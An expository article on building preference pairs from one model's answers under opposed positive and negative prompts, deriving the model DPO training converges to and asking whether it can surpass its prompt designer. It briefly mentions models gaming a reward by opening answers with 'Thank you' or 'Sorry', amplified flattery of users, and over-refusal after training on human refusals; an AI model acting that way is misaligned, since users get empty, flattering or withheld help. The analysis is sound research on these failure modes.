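# Can self-generated preference data exceed the quality of its prompt designer?

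## How one model supplies both answers in a preference pair

Most chat assistants go through preference training late in their development. By then the language model has learned to continue text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and it has usually also learned to follow instructions. Preference training teaches it which of two answers to favour. Each training example, called a preference pair, is a query with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Traditionally a person reads and marks both answers, which is slow and expensive.

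Some methods create preference pairs without anyone having to compare the answers. One model writes both answers, the chosen one under an instruction to behave well (the positive prompt) and the rejected one under an instruction to behave badly (the negative prompt) or under no special instruction. The instructions determine which answer is labelled better, so the designer, meaning the person or team who writes them, never has to judge individual answers. The designer's judgement about answers reaches the model through a few written phrases, which raises the question of whether the trained model can still turn out better than the person who wrote them.

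### Learning from comparisons

The usual mathematics starts from a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good answer $y$ is as a reply to query $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952, turns rewards into choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. When they differ by 1, the rater picks the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

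Predicted choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding ten to both leaves every prediction the same. A preference pair therefore carries information about the quality gap (how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one) but not about how good either answer is in absolute terms. Two mediocre answers can make a useful pair if one is better.

There are two common ways to train on such pairs. The older one first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a separate network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, by minimising

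$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset $D$. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen answers well above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

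Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to query $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange texts on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

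Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The model that maximises the objective above gives each answer the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

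The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the query alone. It is the same for both answers and drops out of the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is a score for each answer,

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

which is positive when the model in training finds the answer likelier than the starting model did. The loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this score in the place of the reward model's:

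$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, both scores are zero, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with most weight on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

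Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind, but the loss is the same whether a person, a coin flip or a prompt determined which answer is $y_w$.

### The prompt decides the label

In *RLCD* (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) label each answer according to the prompt that produced it. They start from a query, which in most of their experiments is the opening of a conversation between a person and an assistant. The text ends with "Assistant:", where the model should continue. Just before that colon, the researchers insert "(giving a helpful response)" for the positive prompt and "(giving an unhelpful response)" for the negative one. To sharpen the contrast, they attach the opposite phrase to the assistant's earlier turns, so that the helpful answer follows supposedly unhelpful ones. The model writes one answer under each prompt. The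 answer from the positive prompt becomes the chosen one and the other becomes the rejected one, and neither a person nor a model checks whether that is right. As in earlier work, Yang and colleagues then use a reward model and reinforcement learning. The trained model answers without the inserted phrase.

One example shows the reason for using two prompts. A user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation now wants to make an ugly claim about that person. Under the positive prompt, the model called this a bad idea and mentioned what might come out in court. Under the negative prompt, it encouraged the user. When the same model wrote two answers under a single prompt, both helped with the smear. Asked to judge them, it favoured one by 58% to 42%, which makes the label mostly noise. Opposed prompts lose the difficult, closely matched pairs, but their labels are right more often.

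Yang and colleagues set two requirements for the prompts. The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to elicit the desired trait, and the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. In practice, they advise taking more care over the similarity, because prompts can have side effects, meaning unintended traits that also differ between the two sets of answers. Training cannot distinguish these from the intended trait. In early trials for harmlessness, the model learned to raise its reward by opening most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts.

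Labelling by prompt can also fail outright if the instruction meant to improve answers makes them worse. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on two Cantonese language models, gives an example. The developers generated some answers under a plain system prompt (standing instructions that the model sees before the query) and others under one that demanded extreme detail. A separate judge model gave the plain answers the higher overall mean, 3.78 against 3.53 for the larger model and 3.25 against 2.79 for the smaller. The developers used the judge's scores to build their pairs, so they avoided this error. A designer who assumed that detail means quality and labelled the detailed answers as better would, on average, have trained the model toward worse answers.

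Developers of released models have used the recipe with a positive prompt and no negative one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, describes making pairs to teach a small model to refuse dangerous requests. The team tried refusals written by people and refusals the model wrote under a system prompt instructing it to refuse, and kept the model's own. The human refusals had low probability under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. The report gives no figures for this comparison, so it is better treated as an engineering judgement than a measurement.

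### Relatives of the method

Context distillation uses only the positive prompt and no rejected answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a long prompt $C$ of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. Their loss is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X))$, where $X$ is a text, $p_0$ the starting model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The loss is zero when the model in training, without the prompt, assigns the same probabilities as the starting model does with it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a current version. The model in training writes the answers and learns to match the probabilities assigned by a frozen copy whose system prompt describes the desired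 character.

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the designer's words guide both the revision of answers and the choice between them. The researchers first had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then used the revisions for training. The resulting model wrote two answers to the same prompt. A feedback model read both, together with one of sixteen written principles drawn at random, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label. Labels from a model that compares finished answers are called AI feedback. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 such comparisons for harmlessness and kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

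Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, took over the prompts of RLCD and added a check on each pair. Their method, DLMA, computes

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid p_-,q)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid p_-,q)}$$

where $q$ is the query, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two prompts, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the answers written under them. Each logarithm tells how much likelier an answer becomes when the positive prompt replaces the negative one. A large positive $R$ supports the label. DLMA then subtracts a multiple of $R$, clipped to lie between −40 and 40, inside the logistic function of the DPO loss. With their settings, a pair with $R=40$ begins training at nearly full weight, a pair with $R=0$ at half weight and a pair with $R=-40$ at almost none. The label never flips, but a doubtful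 pair hardly counts. The check uses the same model and the same two prompts as the writing did, so it brings in no new opinion from outside.

Some related methods change who writes the answers or the prompts. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to train on pairs of answers, one written under a list of character traits and the other without instructions. But a different, larger model writes the chosen answer, so a gain over the starting model may simply come from the larger model's skill. In one variant of *EvoLM* (2026), the positive prompt contains a list of grading criteria written by a model, so the designer influences the answers less directly.

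### What the designer contributes

Human judgement enters almost entirely through the prompts. The table lists what went into RLCD, plus one item from DLMA.

| Input | What it was | Does it come from the designer? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Slightly over 40,000 conversation openings each for harmlessness and helpfulness, from training sets that the company Anthropic had published; 40,000 story premises from the internet | Selection only |
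| Positive and negative prompts | 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, 1 for helpfulness, 3 for story outlines | Yes |
| Pretrained knowledge | Whatever the language model LLaMA had learned from its training text | No |
| Earlier instruction training | None in RLCD; in DLMA, the public Alpaca dataset | Selection only |
| Training settings | Six candidate values for the penalty weight β and four for the length of training; the method's own reward model picked among them | The range, and for story outlines the length itself |
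| Revisions after a look at the results | Fewer mentions of politeness in the prompts | Yes |

The last row is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues did read answers and changed the prompts in response, so the prompts indirectly reflect some of their judgement about finished text. The same is true for any designer who tries several wordings and keeps the best.

Even so, the designer contributes little compared with the model's pretrained knowledge. For helpfulness, the designer writes only two four-word phrases. The model has learned from a great many writers what "helpful" involves when someone asks about tax or a broken boiler. A designer who speaks no Portuguese can write "(giving an accurate Portuguese translation)" and its opposite, and the two sets of answers may well differ in accuracy. This is why it makes sense to ask whether the data can exceed the quality of its designer.

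### Four ways to exceed the designer

The claim that a model is better than its designer can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

*Exceeding the prompted model* means that the trained model, without any prompt, gives better answers than the starting model does under the positive prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that the prompted model is the theoretical upper limit for context distillation, and that DLMA can exceed it. Dhoot and colleagues likewise call the prompted model's score the "prompting ceiling". Yet on altered versions of their test, the best student on two of their four models scored above its own prompted teacher, so the ceiling is the target of training and scores can still exceed it. To show that a trained model exceeds the prompted one, researchers can give both the same queries and compare the results using blind raters or a test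 with known answers. This comparison does not include the person who designed the prompt. The positive prompt has to be a good one, because if ten minutes of rewriting would lift the prompted model past the trained one, the training has beaten little more than a particular wording.

*Exceeding the designer's writing* means giving better answers than the designer could write. The evidence would be a blind comparison with the designer's own attempts at the same queries, made with reasonable time and effort. The comparison should also include the starting model, because a model trained on a wide range of text may already write better Portuguese, or better tax advice, than its designer before preference training begins. Askell and colleagues worried that prompts can only teach a model to imitate some blend of its training text, which would limit it to the level of the people who wrote that text,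 whoever the designer is.

Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons of answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Exceeding the designer's judgement is therefore a more demanding standard than exceeding the designer's writing. The trained model must be right in cases where the designer, shown the candidate answers, could not tell which was right. The designer's own ratings cannot show this. It takes a check that is independent of the model in training, such as a proof checker or a specialist's verdict, and evidence that the designer did no better than chance on the same cases. Ordinary raters can already reach this limit. When Askell and colleagues had paid raters compare models of different sizes, the scores rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters and then barely moved between 13 and 52 billion. They attributed the plateau to the raters' training and incentives,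 not to equal ability in the two largest models. Bai and colleagues give the prospect of AI systems at or beyond human level as one motive for their method, but add that the supervising model must keep pace in ability and stay true to the intended goals.

The remaining sense concerns the designer's aims. A specification is the written statement of those aims, whether a phrase, a list of principles or a whole constitution, and it is usually rougher than the aims themselves. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their sixteen principles ad hoc for research and that more people should refine them. *Exceeding the specification* means serving the designer's aims better than the written words state them. Askell and colleagues saw something like this with their long prompt, which contained no example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

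Evidence for this sense has to come from queries that the specification does not settle, or settles badly. The designer, or the people the system is for, must say what they wanted in those cases, preferably before they see the model's answers, because a fluent answer can easily convince them that they had wanted it all along. The trained model can also fall short of what the designer wanted. When Yang and colleagues wrote prompts about harmlessness alone, the model often gave replies that were harmless, as the prompts required, but useless because they had nothing to do with the conversation.

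## What training on two opposed prompts converges to

A short derivation gives the exact model that training converges to if the designer has unlimited queries, unlimited pairs of answers to each, and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern in the labels. Real training never meets these conditions, but the ideal case shows when the trained model can go beyond the prompted one, and when going beyond it makes the answers worse.

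### From labels to a reward

For a fixed query, let $P_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ (the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the earlier formulas), and let $P_+(y)$ and $P_-(y)$ be its probabilities of giving $y$ under the positive and negative prompts. The model draws one answer from $P_+$ and, independently, one from $P_-$.

Now suppose an onlooker sees the two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, without knowing which prompt produced which. Perhaps $y_1$ came from the positive prompt and $y_2$ from the negative one, which has probability $P_+(y_1)P_-(y_2)$. Or it was the other way round, with probability $P_+(y_2)P_-(y_1)$. The chance that $y_1$ is the chosen answer is therefore

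$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{P_+(y_1)\,P_-(y_2)}{P_+(y_1)\,P_-(y_2)+P_+(y_2)\,P_-(y_1)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $P_-(y_1)P_-(y_2)$ leaves only the ratios $P_+/P_-$, and with

$$r(y)=\log P_+(y)-\log P_-(y)$$

the expression becomes $\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)$. That is the Bradley-Terry model, exactly. For human labels, Bradley-Terry is an assumption about how people choose. Here it follows from the way the pairs are made.

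The reward $r$ measures how strongly an answer suggests that it came from the positive prompt rather than the negative one. An answer three times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one has a reward of $\log 3$, about 1.1. The reward reflects quality only to the extent that the model's answers under the two prompts differ in quality.

The rest is substitution. The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels, so the difference between two answers' scores must equal the difference between their rewards. Since the score is $\beta\log(\pi/P_0)$, the trained model $\pi^*$ satisfies $\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/P_0(y)) = r(y) + \text{constant}$, or

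$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(y)\left(\frac{P_+(y)}{P_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. The older route, through a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, ends at the same place.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove this for any dataset in which chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions. They also show that the same $\pi^*$ minimises

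$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|P_+)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|P_-)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|P_0)$$

so training pulls the model towards the positive prompt's answers, pushes it away from the negative prompt's, and holds it near its starting point. An earlier special case appears in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), where the current model writes the rejected answers and the chosen ones come from an existing dataset.

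The formula requires the two answers to be sampled independently. RLCD draws one random pair of harmlessness phrases for each example, so both answers depend on the same draw, and the formula holds only approximately for the mixture of phrase pairs.

The derivation also helps explain DLMA's check, whose score $R$ is exactly $r(a_1)-r(a_2)$, the difference in this reward between the two answers. Liu and colleagues found it hard to explain directly why the score works and justified it with a hypothesis about how prompts relate to attributes. For pairs written under the same two prompts, $\sigma(R)$ is the probability that $a_1$ is the one from the positive prompt, and this follows without any hypothesis. It is not necessarily the probability that $a_1$ is the better answer.

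DLMA adds an extra term, $\beta_1R$, to the loss. Including this term in the derivation, and ignoring the limits on $R$, changes the exponent from $1/\beta$ to $(1+\beta_1)/\beta$. In the ideal case, the term therefore moves the model further in the same direction without correcting that direction.

### Matching and passing the prompted model

Take the simplest recipe first, in which the rejected answers come from the starting model without any prompt. Then $P_-=P_0$, and with $\beta=1$ the formula reduces to $\pi^*=P_+$. The trained model is the prompted model, and preference training has done the same job as context distillation. With $\beta$ below 1 it goes further:

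$$\log\pi^*(y)=\log P_+(y)+\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}-1\right)\big[\log P_+(y)-\log P_0(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Whatever the prompt made likelier becomes likelier still. At $\beta=0.5$ the model takes the step from unprompted to prompted twice over.

Pan and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the case $\beta=1$ that it is unreasonable to expect answers much better than the chosen ones after DPO. This is true of the formula when $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers are unprompted, but not in general, because the formula allows $\pi^*$ to favour the best of the chosen answers more heavily than $P_+$ does.

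There is also evidence that overshooting can help. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues (not the RLCD team) trained a student model to match a teacher's probabilities on text that the student wrote. Their objective has a factor $\lambda$ that corresponds to $1/\beta$, and its optimum has the same form as the equation above. The teachers were copies of the student trained with reinforcement learning in a single domain, mathematics or code. With $\lambda$ below 1, the student ended up between its starting point and the teacher in both performance and answer length. With $\lambda$ above 1, a single student outperformed all of its teachers on average over four mathematics and three coding benchmarks. But reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves had set the direction of those steps. A phrase in a prompt may set a less useful direction, and the formula extends a bad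 direction as much as a good one. According to *REOPD* (2026), a uniform factor above 1 can amplify extreme peaks in the reward even with good teachers.

A real negative prompt changes the result even at $\beta=1$, where the formula becomes $\pi^*\propto P_+\cdot(P_0/P_-)$. This is the prompted model, reweighted in favour of answers that the negative prompt suppresses. *DreOPD* (2026) applies a related idea to flow-matching models, which are common in image synthesis. It replaces the usual reference model with a mildly degraded one, which widens the contrast with the teacher and so moves the student further beyond the teacher.

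The negative prompt also removes effects that the two prompts share. Suppose that any instruction in parentheses, positive or negative, makes the model open 40% of its answers with "As an assistant", against 10% without an instruction, and that the phrase is unrelated to quality. The phrase then has no effect on the ratio $P_+/P_-$, so the trained model uses it 10% of the time, like the starting model. Context distillation would have copied the 40%. Shared errors also cancel, which is a drawback. If the model gets a date wrong equally often under both prompts, the labels don't train it to get the date right.

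Training reinforces the prompts' side effects rather than canceling them. If the odds that an answer contains an apology are 1.5 times as high under the positive prompt as under the negative one, training multiplies the starting odds of an apology by 1.5 at $\beta=1$, by 2.25 at $\beta=0.5$ and by about 58 at $\beta=0.1$. The same rule applies to the intended trait, so if the prompts affect apologies more than harmfulness, training will too.

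Because the formula multiplies $P_0$, an answer that the starting model could never give stays impossible whatever the prompts. Training can, however, make a rare answer common. If the prompts separate excellent legal explanations from worse ones, a model that writes an excellent one once in a thousand attempts could come to write one most of the time, even if the prompt designer could not write or recognise one.

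### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The model has three possible answers to a query: a good one worth 1, a polite but empty one worth 0.3 and a harmful one worth 0. Without a prompt, it gives them with probabilities $P_0=(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.5)$, for an average worth of 0.36. Under the positive prompt, the probabilities are $P_+=(0.45,\,0.45,\,0.10)$, and the average worth rises to 0.585. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.5 to 0.10, but most of the difference goes to the polite but empty answer.

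The designer chooses between two negative prompts. Negative prompt A gives $P_-=(0.10,\,0.45,\,0.45)$, which means more harmful answers and fewer good ones than the positive prompt, but just as much empty politeness. Negative prompt B gives $P_-=(0.15,\,0.05,\,0.80)$, so its answers are mostly harmful and rarely polite.

With A and $\beta=1$, the ratios $P_+/P_-$ are 4.5, 1 and 0.22. Multiplying them by $P_0$ gives 1.35, 0.2 and 0.11, and dividing by their sum, 1.66, gives 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07 as the trained model's probabilities. With B the ratios are 3, 9 and 0.125, so the empty answer gains most. The table lists the results for these and other combinations.

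| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | β | Good | Polite but empty | Harmful | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt | No prompt | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.585 |
| Positive prompt | No prompt | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Positive prompt | Negative prompt A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Positive prompt | Negative prompt A | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.97 |
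| Positive prompt | Negative prompt B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Positive prompt | Negative prompt B | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | under 0.01 | 0.40 |
| No prompt | Negative prompt A | 1 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

With negative prompt A, the trained model is far better than the prompted one. With B, it is worse, and no choice of $\beta$ fixes this. The best average worth is about 0.55, near $\beta=1.5$. Training harder replaces almost all the harmful answers with empty ones, so a designer who tested only for harm would think the training had worked very well.

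The second row shows a milder case of the same problem. The positive prompt made the empty answer 2.25 times as likely and the good one only 1.5 times as likely, so going past the prompted model shifts the output further towards empty answers.

In the last row the designer has no positive prompt at all. The chosen answers are the starting model's own, worth 0.36 on average, and the trained model still reaches 0.60, slightly more than the positive prompt achieves. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work this case backwards. If the chosen answers come from the starting model and the designer wants to reach a target model $\pi^*$, the ideal source of rejected answers is

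$$P_-(y)\propto P_0(y)\left(\frac{P_0(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

A suitable negative prompt therefore makes the model worse in exactly the ways the target is better. Nobody can check a prompt against a target they do not have, but the formula shows why "as bad as possible" is poor advice for writing a negative prompt.

Pan and colleagues argue that the rejected answers often matter little, but their argument concerns rejected distributions that differ only where the chosen answers rarely fall. It doesn't apply to the example, because prompts A and B differ most on the polite but empty answer, which makes up 45% of the chosen answers.

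### How often the label is right

In the example, choosing the negative prompt whose labels are more often correct selects the wrong one. With A, the label is right for 61% of pairs and wrong for 10%, and the rest are ties. With B, it is right for 74% and wrong for 9%, and the quality gap is also wider, at 0.42 against 0.35. B's problem lies mostly in the few pairs that compare a good answer with an empty one, where the empty answer gets the favourable label three times out of four. Most of B's correct labels come from comparisons with harmful answers, which provide little information about how to choose between good and empty ones.

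If answers differ only in quality, however, label accuracy is a sensible thing to measure, and Yang and colleagues give a simple model of it in support of RLCD. Each prompt has a mean quality $\mu$, and the answers written under it vary around that mean in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between an answer from the positive prompt and one from the negative prompt is then normal too, with mean $\mu_+-\mu_-$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. The label is right when that difference is above zero, so

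$$\text{label accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With no gap, labels are right half the time. A gap of 1 gives 76% and a gap of 3 gives 98%.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues consider AI feedback on two answers written under one prompt. The judge estimates each answer's quality with an error whose standard deviation is also 1, and picks the right answer 75% of the time. Labeling by prompt matches that accuracy with a gap of only about 0.95 between the prompts. With a gap of 3, it is more accurate than the judge even on near-ties, where the two answers differ in quality by at most 0.2. It labels 57.4% of these pairs correctly, against 52.8% for the judge. This is because the prompt that produced an answer is evidence of its quality, while the judge has only its noisy estimates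 of two nearly equal answers. However, near-ties make up only about 1% of pairs when the gap is 3, compared with about 11% of pairs written under a single prompt.

Yang and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the actual gap. They trained a separate reward model on human preferences and measured how often it agreed with RLCD's labels. The two agreed on 54% of harmlessness pairs and 68% of helpfulness pairs when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and on 60% and 74% with 30 billion parameters. (For AI feedback, the figures were 44% and 56% at the smaller size, and 46% and 66% at the larger.) If the reward model were always right, the formula would put the gaps between 0.14 and 0.91, well short of 3. But the reward model makes mistakes, and the instructions behind its human labels differed somewhat from the RLCD prompts, so the true gaps may be wider. Still, the harmlessness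 labels at the smaller size look barely better than chance.

Such noise need not spoil the result, as combining the two models shows. When quality is normal with the same spread under both prompts and nothing else differs, the reward $r$ is a straight line in quality, with a slope equal to the gap. If the starting model's answers also have that spread, around a mean $\mu_0$, the ideal trained model keeps the spread and has mean quality

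$$\mu_0+\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model's outputs have a mean quality of 0, which the positive prompt raises to 0.5 and the negative prompt lowers to −0.5. One label in four is wrong, yet at $\beta=1$ the trained model's mean is 1, twice the mean under the positive prompt. With enough data the errors average out, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones at every level of quality.

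The ideal is not believable at $\beta=0.1$, where the same formula gives a mean of 10. That is ten standard deviations above the starting model's typical answer, and no dataset would contain a single answer that good.

### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

The derivation assumes that the training data include every kind of answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem without this assumption, but for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. The theorem concerns whether a student can learn from comparing two teachers that are both worse than the student. The paper also reports experiments with language models, which belong with the other experimental evidence.

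The task is to sort points into two classes. Each point is a list $x$ of $d$ random numbers, and its true class depends on which side of a plane it falls. A vector $\theta^*$ at right angles to the plane describes the true rule, and every model has a vector $\theta$ of its own. Accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$: a model at 0° is always right, one at 90° is guessing, and one at 36° is right 80% of the time. The better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label for each point and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ the rejected one. When they give the same label, the pair has no effect. On average, the update to the student points in the direction

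$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Each teacher's vector has a part along $\theta^*$, which is its knowledge, and a part at right angles to it, which is its error. The better teacher has more of the first, so the difference always points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. The errors may still push the student off course. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that student and teachers make with $\theta^*$, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for their errors, with all vectors scaled to length 1. The student improves if

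$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The angle brackets on the right measure how much the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's error. Only that aligned part can do harm at the start of training.

If the teachers' errors point in random directions, alignment is unlikely, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

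The theorem establishes that weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but the improvement can be small. If all three errors are exactly perpendicular, training along the update direction above brings the student to a peak accuracy of 80.2%. After that the teachers' errors accumulate, and with endless training the student's accuracy would fall towards 57%, below that of both teachers. Geng and colleagues also describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training.

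Random, independent errors are also a generous assumption. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed sources of answers differ in fixed habits. If a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of rejected ones have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

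$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 40%, that is 70%. More data from the same two sources only confirms the pattern. The average can also hide it. If a habit is more common in the chosen answers in mathematics but in the rejected ones in coding, the difference may vanish overall while the model learns both shortcuts. When Curci and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on answers from two fixed models, its average benchmark score fell by 0.14 percentage points across the model pairs they tried. The original dataset, with answers from many models and labels from a judge, raised it by 4.80 points. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the difference.

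With opposed prompts, both teachers are the student itself under different instructions, so their errors are not independent of the student's or of each other's. The theorem's corollary about random teachers no longer applies, though the inequality still does, and it separates three situations. (What follows is an inference from it, since Geng and colleagues do not discuss prompts.)

An error of the same size under both prompts cancels in $e_c-e_r$, as in the ideal formula, so the training signal neither adds to it nor corrects it. The many habits of style that a model keeps whatever its instructions also cancel, so responses from one model under two prompts should have fewer irrelevant differences than responses from two different models.

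Training is guaranteed to improve the student if the negative prompt enlarges the student's own error and the positive prompt shrinks it, because the right side of the inequality is then negative. In the extreme case, where all three models make the same kind of error to different degrees, the 80% student with teachers at 70% and 60% would pass through perfect accuracy during training, because the contrast between the prompts isolates exactly the error the student needs to correct.

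But the positive prompt may strengthen one of the student's faults. A model inclined to agree with its users may flatter them even more when told to be helpful, and its helpful and unhelpful answers would then differ in flattery as well as in usefulness. With the accuracies in the example, training begins to hurt once the chosen teacher's component in the direction of the student's error exceeds the rejected teacher's by more than about 0.2, on a scale where each model's whole vector has length 1. A gap this large rarely arises by chance between independent teachers, but it might be routine when a model answers under a prompt that appeals to its own misconceptions.

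### Where practice departs from the ideal

A real dataset usually has one pair of answers for each query, out of a vast number of possible answers. Pan and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, that DPO does not raise the probability of an excellent answer that never appears among the candidates. In an actual network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probability of answers outside the data. This lets a model generalise from a few thousand comparisons, but it can also make the model worse in ways the formula does not predict.

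Early stopping is the more benign departure from the ideal model. When $\beta$ is small, the ideal model is extreme. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer twice as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one has its probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before normalisation. Developers stop training long before that, so a real model usually gets only part of the way to the ideal one. Where a side effect grows faster than the intended trait, stopping early limits the damage. In the logistic regression model, early stopping determines whether there is any gain at all.

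Training can also cause likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen answer falls. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so the loss can shrink while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's score falls faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) documents this in a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's human preference data. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

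Some of this is harmless, and even the ideal formula lowers the probability of some chosen answers. In the worked example with negative prompt A, the empty answer is chosen in 45% of pairs, yet its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Won and colleagues suggest that training for a broad goal, such as following instructions well, naturally spreads probability over many acceptable answers and away from the particular ones in the data.

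Preference training can also make the preferred answer much less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single query with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They attribute this to how language models represent words as vectors, with related meanings close together. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so raising one and lowering the other cancels the shared part. The remaining direction has little to do with saying no, and other words along it become more likely.

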